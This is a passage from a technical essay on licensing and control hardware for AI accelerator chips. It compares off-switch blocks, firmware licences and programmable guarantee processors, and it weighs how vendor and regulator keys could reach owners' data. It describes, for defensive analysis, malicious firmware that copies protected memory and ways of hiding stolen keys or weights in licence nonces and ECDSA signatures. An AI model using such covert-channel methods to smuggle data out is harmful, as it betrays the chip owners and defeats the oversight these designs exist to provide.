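The design does much less to prevent someone from blocking legitimate use. The authoriser can stop any chip by not signing, and the block cannot distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Faults could also stop a chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of losing at least one. Petrie reasonably expects the usual tests of chip components to keep flaws under control, but the failure rate must be very low because the design needs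 every block to work.

### Licensing in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier proposed a version that needed no new silicon, in which a firmware update would make existing chips require licences. Each licence would contain an allowance of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The firmware would check that the identity matched the chip, that the licence number was higher than any it had already used, that the allowance was reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the regulator's signature was valid. It would then count clock cycles and halt the chip when the allowance ran out.

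The approach was attractive because it could be deployed quickly. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary secure boot and rollback protection. Hardware-based licensing would follow in two to four years and could use the same licences. More than a year has passed, and no chip on sale is publicly known to have either form of licensing.

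Existing chips weren't ideal for this check, because the firmware needs to record each licence somewhere the owner can't rewrite, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip running continuously at 1.5 billion cycles per second would need about 240 fuses to last five years on Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles. Larger licences would use fewer fuses, but the regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

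For a two-key chip, the more serious problem is where the regulator's public key is stored. Petrie put it inside the firmware file, where the chipmaker's signature protects it from the owner. But nothing protects it from the chipmaker, who could sign a new version with a different regulator's key or with no licence check at all. Only the vendor's code limits what either key can do. If the firmware had a bug in the code that reads licences, someone with the policy key might be able to take over the controller running it, along with everything that controller could reach.

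Firmware does have one real advantage over fixed circuits, which is that the vendor can repair it.

### A programmable guarantee processor

The two licensing designs can only limit how much a chip computes, whereas the guarantee processor in the FlexHEG proposal could enforce rules about what the chip computes. Petrie and Aarne want this processor to run general-purpose code, see the accelerator's workload and be able to stop the accelerator. In the version they consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor.

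They explain how it could limit the total computation that goes into one AI model, even when many accelerators share the work. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of how many operations every contributing accelerator has performed. When an accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches this log. The receiving processor adds any accelerators missing from its own log and, for those in both logs, keeps the higher count.

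Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator avoids double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

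The guarantee processor could also stop a developer from splitting a large training run into several smaller ones by delaying data from outside the system. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. A licence gate couldn't enforce a rule like this, because it counts its own operations and can't detect whether they belong to one large job or many small ones.

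The extra hardware need not be large. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor with about 1/192 (roughly 0.5%) of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units. The main drawback for the owner is how much the processor can see and do. It can read the workload, it controls the route by which data leaves, and enough signatories acting together can replace its code. If they approved an update that copied model weights to an outside address, the hardware would not stop the copying. Buyers would have to check every update, even if the design were open source.

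Ansari compares the two designs mainly by how well they resist a cheating owner. A single processor in a tamper-proof enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks. However, it is also a single point of failure, and no one has worked out how much it would slow the chip. Ansari favours enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. An owner more worried about the key holders would probably choose the blocks.

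### Flexible rules against fixed limits

| Design | What the policy side can send | What it can enforce | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's embedded off-switch | An amount of use | How much the chip computes | Fixed circuits |
| Petrie's firmware licensing | An amount of use | How much the chip computes | The vendor's code |
| El-Hadedy's gate | A complete job | Which jobs run | Fixed logic, once configured, that carries out any authenticated job |
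| Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor | New code, with enough signatures | Almost any rule about the workload | Current code, which an update can replace |

Enforcing a rule about the purpose of a computation requires something on the chip that can examine the computation, and enforcing rules that no one has written yet requires something programmable. Each makes it harder to prove what a key holder could never do. An engineer can cover every possible licence for Petrie's block with one statement about a counter, but a proof for a guarantee processor would have to cover every program that the signatories might approve.

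Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, says that no general procedure can answer such questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Petrie and Aarne mention it as a possible obstacle to checking AI workloads, and it poses the same problem for checking guarantee code. A real chip has finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but testing every program that would fit in the memory is infeasible. People can still prove properties of a particular program, but they would need a new proof for every update, and the owner would have to trust the signatories to reject any update without one.

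El-Hadedy's gate is an intermediate case. The proof shows that the gate will release any approved job of up to 32 settings whole and only once. It doesn't show that the job is harmless, because that depends on what the settings make the accelerator do.

A designer might combine the approaches by letting programmable code examine the workload but connecting it to the accelerator only through an enable line. The code could then stop the accelerator but couldn't alter its results or send files. It could still leak information slowly through the pattern of stops and starts. At one decision per second, it could leak up to 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a large model's weights but more than enough for a password. Such a chip would be much safer than an unrestricted guarantee processor, but it would fail the strict definition of restrict-only.

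Petrie's ideas for extending the embedded off-switch have the same difficulty. Future licences might permit computation only with particular model weights, and the blocks might sign a record of the computations they had allowed. Both would be useful to a regulator, but a block that checks weights has to examine them, and a signed record is an output that depends on what the owner has been doing.

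Fixed limits also make security flaws harder to repair. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the signatories promised never to change some minimum version of the rules, no one could repair a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation. A flaw in a licence gate built into silicon is even harder to deal with, because even a cooperative owner can't install a repair. This is a good reason to keep the gate very small.

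A simple gate can still support complicated rules if people apply them outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew licences only after auditors received evidence that the chips complied with the agreed rules. The auditors could examine training records or inspect the data centre, and they could change their methods without changing the chip. The owner would have to show the auditors more than a guarantee processor would need to reveal, and enforcement would be slower. In the earlier example, an owner caught breaking the rules on day 6 could keep computing until day 15.

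## Limiting how much use the policy key can take away

The nine days that a chip keeps running after a cut-off are inconvenient for the regulator, but they are the only protection the licence gate offers an owner who has been cut off unfairly. The holder of a restrict-only key can still disable every chip the key governs by not signing licence renewals. A designer can limit this power by choosing what a chip does without a licence, the minimum computation that no signer can take away, how many signatures a renewal needs and how long each licence lasts.

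### When no licence arrives

Proposals usually have the chip stop completely. Under Petrie's firmware licensing, a chip without a valid licence refuses all computation. This suits a regulator because a smuggled chip soon becomes worthless. CNAS also proposes blocking chips with outdated firmware, which would force owners to install security fixes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large-scale AI development on chips that have already left the factory.

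Owners have less reason to like a full stop, though it is simple to audit and makes their chips less attractive to thieves. They care most that it be reversible. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chip that proves its location by answering a challenge over a local 5G cell within a time limit. The design it builds on erased a key after a failed check, so the chip could never boot again. *5G CATS* sets the time limit so that about one in a thousand replies from compliant chips arrives too late. With permanent erasure, a compliant chip would have only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of still working after 1,000 checks, which would take about six weeks at one check an hour.

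Rajaraman and colleagues therefore use short licences, which they call leases. A chip that fails a check stops when its lease expires and resumes when it passes a later check. The verifier flags a chip only if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. They calculate that an honest chip would fail that many in about one in a million windows of 1,000 checks. This assumes that failures are independent, but if a site's 5G cell went down for nine hours and the verifier checked hourly, every chip in the building could be flagged at once.

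Slowing a chip down is gentler than shutting it off. One scheme in Ansari's survey cuts a chip to 1% of its performance, so an owner with 10,000 chips would keep the equivalent of 100, perhaps enough to save work and close down jobs properly. A regulator might also be more willing to enforce a rule if doing so didn't shut down a hospital's systems. However, a smuggler would keep the same 1%, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that anyone who gets round the slowdown can use the chip illicitly.

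A fixed minimum could instead let chips run at full speed, but only in small groups. The table compares the three approaches, using clusters of eight chips as an example.

| Without a licence | Owner of 8 chips keeps | Owner of 10,000 chips keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing | Nothing |
| Slow to 1% | Less than a tenth of one chip's output | The output of 100 chips |
| Full speed in clusters of up to 8 | Everything | All 10,000 chips, in 1,250 separate clusters |

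The regulator's case for the last option is that it targets very large training runs, which are the regulator's main concern, and leaves small users alone. Owners would keep most of the value of their chips unless they needed to train large models.

### A baseline that no signer can withdraw

The FlexHEG proposal calls such a minimum a baseline ruleset. Its guarantee processor would fall back to this ruleset when its licence or current rules expired. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare it to a bill of rights. They argue that if the ruleset allows all computation at a small enough scale, no one can censor small models everywhere.

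The idea fits the earlier definition of restrict-only, in which *F* is what the chip could do when new and *P*(*s*) is what it permits in policy state *s*. Let *B* be the baseline. The chip guarantees it if

*B* ⊆ *P*(*s*) ⊆ *F*

for every state that policy-signed messages, or their absence, can produce. Petrie's off-switch satisfies only the right-hand side, because *P*(*s*) is empty once the allowance runs out.

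FlexHEG's baseline could protect two kinds of computation, the first being anything that runs on a small cluster. The cluster would have to be too small to do anything highly dangerous, or so small that a malicious actor could easily find as many ungoverned chips elsewhere. The chips would also have to confirm that little data could leave the cluster, because otherwise an owner could join many small clusters into a large one.

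The other is any workload that the authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular AI model running with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. They couldn't later withdraw their approval. If they approved most popular models, most of the chips that serve those models could run without a licence, and only developers would need one. A signer could then use far fewer chips as leverage. But the authorities might approve a model years before anyone discovered how it could be misused. A state that could approve its own workloads could also undermine the international rules.

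A fixed circuit could probably handle the small-cluster part. A designer could put Petrie's packet-switching blocks on the fast links between chips instead of inside the arithmetic circuits, so that a chip without a licence would lose the links but still compute. This would be less secure, because a chip has far fewer links than adders, so an attacker would have fewer blocks to defeat. Recognising approved workloads would be harder for a fixed circuit.

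Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very challenging to implement in early versions, even with a programmable processor. As with any fixed rule, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation. An owner who found a flaw that let small clusters work together could deliberately let their licence lapse and use the flaw for as long as the chips lasted. AI methods also improve, so a computation that was harmless when the chip was made might become harmful.

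### How high to set it

Petrie and Aarne describe a dilemma in setting the baseline. If it is too high, the licence no longer gives the regulator much control, but if it is too low, the baseline is nearly useless to the owner.

The level includes both the number of chips in a cluster and the speed of the connection between clusters. The speed may matter more, because developers can train one model across several sites. Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication outside an authorised group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that allowing fast links only within authorised groups would directly block the communication needed for DiLoCo, a method of distributed training. Ansari is more doubtful, because startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet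 speeds.

The arithmetic supports Ansari at 1 gigabyte per second. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a cluster could send a full copy in 20 seconds. If the clusters exchanged copies once an hour, they would spend less than 1% of their time sending them. At 1 megabyte per second, the same copy would take more than five and a half hours.

The slower limit could still leave owners with a useful chip. One megabyte is about a million characters of English text, so a small cluster could answer many written questions each second. The limit needs to apply only to data leaving the cluster, so the owner could still load a large model quickly from ordinary storage. It would hamper video services and scientific simulations that span many chips much more. Ansari found no quantitative study of what limit would prevent frontier training but permit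 legitimate supercomputing, so anyone setting a baseline today would have to guess.

Even a well-chosen baseline would give less protection to a company that trains new models than to one that serves existing ones. Aarne and Petrie also expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

### Rules that expire

Rules can expire, as licences can. In FlexHEG, a ruleset is part of the firmware, and Aarne and Petrie's basic version requires every approver, each a major state or group of states, to sign a new one. Each ruleset would have an expiry date, perhaps three months away, enforced by a clock on the device. The earliest versions might last only a month so that bugs could be fixed quickly. Once a ruleset expired, the device would lock down or fall back to the baseline. On the two-key chip, where the policy key can't authorise code, the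 equivalent would be a signed set of parameter values with an expiry date.

Expiry dates are meant to make everyone adopt new rules. Without them, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter ruleset and then be the only one not bound by it.

Expiry also gives each approver leverage. If the approvers can't agree on the next ruleset, every chip locks down, so one of them could demand concessions by threatening not to sign as the date approached. Refusing would normally lock that approver's own chips too, which discourages the threat. But Aarne and Petrie worry about an approver that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. It could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign while its own kept working.

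Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers keep the current ruleset in force for longer, even though changing the rules still requires all of them.

### Three approvers and one deadline

Suppose states A, B and C are the approvers and the current rules expire on 31 March. State A says it will sign nothing until the others share a valuable technology. Whether A can block an extension depends on how many signatures the extension needs.

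| Signatures needed for an extension | Result of A's refusal | Who can force a lapse | Who can secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B or C extends the rules alone | Only all three together | Any one state |
| 2 | B and C extend the rules together | Any two states | Any two states |
| 3 | Every chip lapses | Any one state | Only all three together |

Requiring only one signature makes A's threat empty, but it creates a different problem. Suppose the talks succeed and all three states sign stricter rules in March. State C could also sign a secret extension of the old rules and use it in a hidden data centre. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

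Requiring three signatures prevents this unless all three states take part, but it lets A threaten everyone's use of their chips by withholding its signature. With two signatures, no state can do either alone, although any two could still pressure the third. If the chips have no useful baseline, requiring two signatures looks like the best of the three choices.

Aarne and Petrie suggest other defences against secret extensions. Chips could report which ruleset they were running, but a state could claim the chips in its hidden data centre had been lost in transit. Each approver's signing key could also sit inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed, so the approver couldn't secretly sign two conflicting rulesets for the same period. They leave the details of this to future research.

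A usable baseline would make the choice less important. Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research and development, the chips might not need an extension mechanism. They also consider keeping the veto deliberately, arguing that AI development affects everyone and should require every major party's consent. Chips used for research could then be subject to the veto, while chips that run existing services would keep the baseline.

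Extensions don't solve the hostage problem for licences, because each licence can name a single chip. States A and B could renew their own licences and withhold C's without losing any computing themselves. If a licence needed two of the three signatures, C would need help from only A or B. If it needed only one, C could license its own chips indefinitely, and nobody could cut it off for breaking the rules.

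### How long a licence should last

A longer licence gives an owner more time to respond to a cut-off, but it makes a regulator wait longer to enforce a new rule. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a device with a three-month licence could go up to three months without applying a new update.

The table below compares a daily licence with a 90-day one, assuming that licences are measured in calendar time, that owners renew each one as it expires and that renewal dates are spread evenly across the chips. The regulator enforces a new rule by refusing to renew a chip's licence until the owner adopts the rule.

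| | Daily licence | 90-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Time an owner can run after a cut-off | Up to 1 day; 12 hours on average | Up to 90 days; 45 on average |
| Time before a new rule binds every chip | 1 day | 90 days |
| Both maximums if owners hold one spare licence | 2 days | 180 days |
| Share of chips that stop if nobody can sign for three days | All | About 3% |
| Licences per chip over five years | About 1,830 | About 20 |

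The maximums in the first two rows are the same because both are the time left on the current licence. A longer licence gives an owner more protection from an unfair cut-off, but it delays a fair one by the same amount. If a regulator using 90-day licences had to change the rule in an emergency, half the chips would still be running under the old rule after 45 days.

For the off-switch, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to restore a broken network connection or send licences by another route. Spare licences would help too, but owners could stockpile them in case of a cut-off. Petrie's earlier firmware paper suggests that regulators could ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

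If a licence allows a set amount of work rather than a set number of days, an owner could secretly save up permission by leaving chips idle. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this.

Long licences also give little protection against power cuts, which erase the remaining allowance in both of Petrie's designs. The owner could load a spare licence with the firmware design, but a spare would probably be useless with the off-switch, because the block would generate a new random nonce after restarting. An owner who had fallen out with the regulator would therefore have to avoid restarting any such chip, even for repairs.

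An expiry date would avoid some of these problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes licences that name a chip and a date, which an owner could deliver on a physical drive to a data centre with no internet connection. If a chip accepted the same licence again after a restart, a power cut would not use up the licence. But the chip would need a clock that kept time without mains power, and an owner who could turn the clock back could extend the licence.

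Renewing dated licences early also helps. Suppose each licence lasts seven days from signing and the owner gets a new one every three days. The owner always has at least four days left, enough to survive a three-day failure, and the regulator never has to wait more than a week for a licence to expire. Petrie and Aarne suggest making frequent renewal easier with a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so licences could enter a secure data centre without data leaving by the same route. A diode wouldn't work for the off-switch, which has to send out a nonce before it can receive a licence.

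A week is still a short time to settle a dispute between states. Owners would find short licences much easier to accept on a chip with a usable baseline, because they could keep serving their customers after the licence expired.

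## Keeping both keys away from the owner's data

A baseline protects an owner's use of the chips, but not the data on them. The policy key is easier to keep away from that data because, on the example chip, it signs licences and parameter values. The vendor key is harder because it signs code, and on current chips some of that code can read almost anything.

### What Nvidia's controllers can reach

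An Nvidia GPU contains small control processors alongside its arithmetic units. RISC-V (2025), the organisation behind an open processor design that Nvidia uses, says there are between 10 and 40 per chipset. The most powerful one described is the GPU System Processor, or GSP. Petrie and Aarne's quotation about its "full access" traces back to a talk by Frans Sijstermans, an Nvidia vice president, which RISC-V summarised. The owner's computer sends the GSP high-level requests, and the GSP turns them into settings for the GPU's control registers. Its access includes the memory controllers, which, in RISC-V's words, "need to be very carefully managed in the software". If so, the main safeguard against GSP firmware misusing its access is the firmware's own code.

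This firmware changes often. Nvidia's driver documentation lists GSP firmware files that come with the driver, in a folder named after the driver version, so an owner who updates the driver may also install new vendor-signed code on the GPU.

The chips do give some of their internal code more access than the rest. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the controllers in Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation before the H100, and in earlier generations. Code on these controllers runs at one of three security levels. Code at the top level "has access to pretty much everything on the chip", and a boot ROM checks its signature. Only top-level code can set up the chip's write-protected region of memory, so the GSP's main firmware, which runs at the middle level, can't.

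*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public account of how the H100 handles protected data. Gu and colleagues intercepted messages between the driver and the chip, and found that GSP firmware handles protected data in normal operation. When the driver needs something from the GPU's protected memory, the GSP encrypts a copy and puts it in a buffer that the driver can read. They logged 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP during the life of one virtual machine, 453 of them reads. The GSP also helps negotiate the master secret from which all 44 keys that protect traffic between the CPU and the GPU are derived.

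Nvidia could therefore probably sign a version of this firmware that copies the owner's data elsewhere. Nothing in the analysis suggests that it has, but most of the relevant firmware is closed, so outsiders have little way to check.

*FAARM* (2025) describes MOLE, an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs that illustrates what malicious controller firmware can do. An attacker who controls the operating system loads the firmware through the ordinary driver interface. The firmware can then copy data out of protected memory or silently change an AI model's outputs. *FAARM* proposes running only up-to-date firmware signed by the vendor, which prevents anyone except the vendor from loading malicious firmware.

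### What confidential computing protects against

Vendors already sell confidential computing, which keeps data private while a machine processes it. They designed it mainly for customers who rent cloud computers and don't want the cloud company to read their data.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a recent version. An Intel processor encrypts the customer's memory, and the link to the GPU and the links between GPUs are also encrypted. The GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation passes. The host's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, never get the keys to the customer's memory. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) cite an overhead of under 7% for running a model with 8 billion parameters on an H100-class system, and almost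 none for one with 70 billion.

Data still has to be unencrypted while the GPU works on it, so the H100 uses a firewall to keep the host out. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the GPU's 16 MB register window in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, only 1,042 reads did, or 0.02%. They couldn't establish what all of those registers do, because Nvidia doesn't publish the specifications. The firewall blocks access from the host, but the GSP is already behind it.

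*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what a customer of AMD's equivalent for CPUs has to take on trust: that AMD put no back doors in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, that its security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its key service hands out authentic certificates. The paper describes the result as "concentrated trust in one" party instead of trust in many. The assumption about firmware has already failed once, on the first generation of these chips, when researchers chained flaws together to extract the secret behind the attestation keys, which let them forge reports.

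Customers still have to trust the vendor, partly because it also supplies the evidence they use to check the chip. An H100's attestation report is verified through a chain of certificates that ends with Nvidia's own. The customer's software then compares the reported firmware hashes with reference values from an Nvidia service. If Nvidia signed dishonest firmware and added its hash to the reference values, every check would pass.

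Allen and colleagues also consider a manufacturer and a spy agency issuing valid attestations for a fake device. They say this wouldn't necessarily let the conspirators decrypt data on a machine that was already running, but the conspirators could add the fake device to a customer's network, perhaps without anyone noticing.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) takes a more relaxed view, treating trust in the vendor as unavoidable but limited. A platform can't misreport its firmware version, and every user of the hardware runs the same firmware, so an operator can't use the firmware to target one victim. This reasoning holds up well if the attacker is a dishonest cloud company, but less well if it is the vendor, which could sign a special build for one customer's machines. The vendor could also add that build to its own reference list, so the customer would have to compare its firmware hash with other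 customers' to have a chance of noticing.

When a company runs its own chips in its own building, it is the host, so confidential computing mostly protects its customers' data from the company itself. It does much less to protect the company from Nvidia.

### Hardware barriers and the key each one limits

To keep a vendor's code away from the owner's data, the chip has to block access no matter what the code does. Several kinds of barrier can help, though most were designed to stop someone other than the vendor.

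The policy key can be kept away from the owner's data by having no bus between the licence circuit and the accelerator's memory. Then even a malformed licence that took over the whole circuit couldn't make it read the weights. In Petrie's blocks, there must also be no wire from the working logic, which handles the owner's numbers, to the nonce generator a few micrometres away.

**Address filters** can limit which memory firmware signed with the vendor key can reach. The Linux kernel documentation describes a unit in each Falcon controller that controls which memory the controller's copying circuit may access. A stricter version could have its limits built into the wiring. Suppose the firmware needs a 64 MB window for messages and logs on a chip with 80 GB of memory. An address on that chip has 37 bits, 26 of which are needed to give a position within the window. If the window starts at a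 multiple of its own size, the filter only has to compare the other 11 bits with a fixed pattern and block every address that doesn't match.

The filter also has to cover requests that other circuits make on the firmware's behalf. The H100 has copy engines that move data on command from software, so firmware that couldn't read the weights itself might use one to copy them into the firmware's 64 MB window. Each request would need a hardware label recording what started it, and the filter would have to check both the label and the address.

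A vendor would object that its firmware needs access to memory. Some of the firmware's work can finish early. For example, controllers have to calibrate the memory at startup, but they can do that before the owner loads any data and then lose access until the next restart. Managing memory while programs run is harder. According to Nvidia, the driver on the CPU traditionally did the GSP's work, so a designer could move some of it back to a computer the owner controls. The chip would probably be slower, and the driver is still largely Nvidia's code. However, Nvidia has published the source of its kernel modules, and the owner can decide when to install a new version.

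**Register privilege levels** let a control register accept changes only from code of sufficient rank. On the Falcon controllers, they separate pieces of vendor code from each other and from the host. They don't limit the vendor key, because the vendor can sign code at the top level. They would limit it if the chip had a level above any signed code. The boot ROM could set the most important registers, such as any that configure the address filter, and lock them until the next restart.

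**Secrets that depend on the code.** These limit the vendor key's reach into stored data. The chip holds a secret *S* that no software can read. At startup, hardware combines *S* with a hash of the firmware *C* to make a key:

*K* = hash(*S*, hash(*C*))

If the firmware changes by even one bit, the chip produces a different key. The H100 derives the key that signs its attestation reports in roughly this way. An owner could encrypt model weights on disk with a key derived the same way. If the vendor later signed a malicious version of the firmware and somebody installed it, that version couldn't compute the old key to decrypt the files. To install a genuine update, the owner would have to decrypt the files under the old firmware and re-encrypt them for the new one.

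This works only if *S* stays secret. If firmware could read *S*, it could compute any other version's key, and the attack on AMD's chips shows that such secrets can leak. The vendor must not keep a copy either. The chip could generate *S* itself, or the owner could add a second secret to the calculation. Even then, the method doesn't protect weights the owner loads into memory while malicious firmware is running.

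**Debug ports closed by fuses.** A debug port may be able to read memory without any help from firmware, so the factory sets a fuse that closes it. The same fuse should close the factory's test circuits, which can often read internal registers. This limits the vendor key and also stops a thief with physical access. If the vendor later reopens the port with the owner's consent, it would be safer for hardware to erase the memory and keys first. The vendor's engineers would then lose whatever was in memory when a fault occurred, so the owner might have to reproduce the fault with dummy data. On the H100, the SEC2 security controller can similarly trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible to the host.

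| Barrier | Key it limits | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No connection from the licence circuit to memory | Policy | A hidden wire |
| Fixed address filter | Vendor | Another circuit that copies data for the firmware |
| Register privilege levels | Neither, unless some registers are closed to all signed code | Vendor code signed for the top level |
| Secret that depends on the code | Vendor, for stored data | Firmware or a vendor that learns *S* |
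| Debug port closed by a fuse | Vendor | A test circuit that the fuse doesn't cover |

A buyer would need several of these protections together. If replaceable firmware sets up any of them, the vendor may be able to sign a version that doesn't. Even vendor firmware that couldn't read memory would have access to some information. Firmware that manages power has to measure it, and Petrie and Aarne note that patterns of power use could help identify the type of workload. This information would reveal much less than the weights themselves, but a company might not want the vendor to know when it starts a large training run.

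### When the rules require inspection

These barriers suit a chip whose regulator only needs to count operations, but they hinder a regulator that wants to know, for example, whether the chip is running reinforcement learning.

FlexHEG's guarantee processor would have to inspect the workload, and Petrie and Aarne suggest letting it read the accelerator's memory directly. That conflicts with confidential computing, which at the time blocked outside devices from reading an Nvidia GPU's memory. They expected that Nvidia might have to change this. The owner would then rely on the GPU to give access to the guarantee processor and no other outside device.

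Reading data is less of a threat than exporting it. A guarantee processor could check the workload locally and give the owner a signed certificate of compliance, which could fit in less than a kilobyte. The owner could choose whether to show the certificate to anyone and would not have to export any other data. The alternative is to send logs to an auditor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a description of one accelerator's operations would take about 10 kB per second, or 864 MB a day. Logs from 100,000 accelerators would total about 86 terabytes a day and describe the owner's methods in detail.

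They also discuss compromises. The hardware could store only hashes of memory snapshots taken at random times. In an audit, the developer would produce the full snapshots, and the hashes would show whether they were genuine. Logs could stay on site like an aircraft's flight recorder, unread unless there was an incident. Alternatively, the regulator could receive the logs after a delay, once the secrets in them had lost some of their value.

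Local checks can be wrong, and a developer whose legitimate workload failed one might have to reveal the workload to prove it was legitimate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead trigger the same false alarm with a different workload that it didn't mind sharing. This would work for simple mistakes, but it might be difficult if the check were itself an AI model, which they also suggest.

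Hardware must also enforce the promise that data will stay on site, because the signatories can change the guarantee processor's code. Ideally, the processor's only output would be a certificate in a fixed format, which would go to the owner and not straight to a network. By that standard, the network card is a bad place for the processor. The card can read the accelerator's memory and already handles traffic between machines, which would make it very effective for stealing data. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising part for an outside group to modify because of the same two abilities.

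Even a fixed-format certificate could carry a little hidden information. A signature made with ECDSA, a common algorithm, depends on a random number that the signer picks. A malicious processor could use 32 bytes of stolen data as that number, and anyone who knew its signing key could recover the data from the signature. One certificate a day would be far too slow to leak a model, but a single certificate could leak a strong encryption key, which is 32 bytes long.

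### Data hidden in licence requests

Licence requests have the same problem on a larger scale. Petrie acknowledges that the nonces leaving a chip may worry owners, especially those whose data centres have no outside network connection, and puts this output at about 10 kB. That roughly fits a chip with 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each sending a 128-bit (16-byte) nonce twice a day, the most that one chip could send is

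10,000 × 16 × 2 = 320,000 bytes, or 320 kB a day.

| Source of requests | Most data per day | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 320 kB | About 8,600 years |
| 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each | 3.2 GB | About 10 months |
| 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each | 32 GB | About a month |

A terabyte can hold a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. The leak would require a maliciously designed block with a hidden connection that put the owner's data where the random number should be. Neither key could create that connection after manufacture. Someone would also have to collect the nonces, either at the oversight body or in transit.

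The real rate would be lower because the blocks would have to divide the weights among themselves and label each piece so that the thief could put them in order. If they picked pieces at random instead, the first terabyte would contain only about 63% of the weights, even ignoring the labels, because many pieces would be repeats. With weekly licences, the theft would take more than a year instead of a month.

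However, a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could ask for the 256-bit decryption key instead, which fits in two nonces. No limit on the number of requests would prevent that.

The owner can't detect this leak by running statistical tests on the nonces. A malicious block would encrypt the stolen data before sending it, and well-encrypted data is indistinguishable from random numbers to anyone without the key.

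Petrie's alternative block makes its nonce from an identity number and a licence count, which would expose the leak. If block 4,217 has used 53 licences, the owner can work out what its next request should contain. A simple filter at the edge of the data centre could compare every request with the expected value and stop any that differed. The block could still leak data through the timing of its requests, but the filter could send them all at fixed times.

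The regulator gives up some security in return. Recording the licence count requires a high voltage from outside the block. Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable that supply. The count would then stay the same, and the owner might be able to reuse one licence repeatedly.

Random nonces could also be safe if the owner helped to choose them. The block would pick a random number *r* and show the owner a hash of it. The owner would reply with another random number, *v*, and the block would combine the two bit by bit (exclusive or) to make the nonce. The owner could then use *v* to recover *r* and check it against the hash. Because the block commits to *r* before it sees *v*, it can't control the nonce, and *v*, which the thief doesn't know, scrambles anything hidden in *r*. The owner can't control the nonce either, so old licences remain useless. The block already needs a hash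 circuit to check signatures, so the extra hardware should be small. A block could still leak a little by failing to answer, but the owner would notice if that happened often.

### Licences over a one-way link

An owner with very sensitive data may prefer to have no outgoing connection, which a data diode makes possible. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the outside end and a receiver at the inside end. A software flaw can't make it carry data out, because the inside end has no transmitter.

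The receiver can't confirm that a message has arrived or ask for it again, so the sender has to repeat everything or add error-correcting data. That is practical for licences. If each licence were a 64-byte signature, sending two a day for each of 10,000 blocks on 100,000 chips would take 128 GB a day. That averages about 12 megabits per second, which is less than many home internet connections can carry.

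Licences that name a chip and a date, or a chip and a licence number, work well with a diode. Petrie's main design uses random nonces instead, so someone would have to carry 16 GB of apparently random numbers out of the building for every round of licences, and security staff at such a site are there to prevent that kind of transfer.

The counter-based blocks could work with a diode. The authoriser knows how many licences it has issued to each block, so it can calculate the next nonce and sign a licence without receiving a request. If a licence got lost, the authoriser could resend it with the later ones, and the block would accept them in order. However, the regulator would need inspectors to find out whether the chips had used their earlier licences or the owner was saving them up.

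A diode also limits what the holder of either key could do with data they shouldn't have reached. Vendor firmware that read the weights could not send them out through the licence link, even if every barrier on the chip had failed. The owner controls this protection and can buy the diode from a company with no connection to the chipmaker. A diode suits a site that only trains models and exports the results under supervision. But a site that answers customers' questions has to send data out all day, and malicious firmware might be able to hide stolen data in the answers.

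## Stopping a firmware signer from widening the limits later

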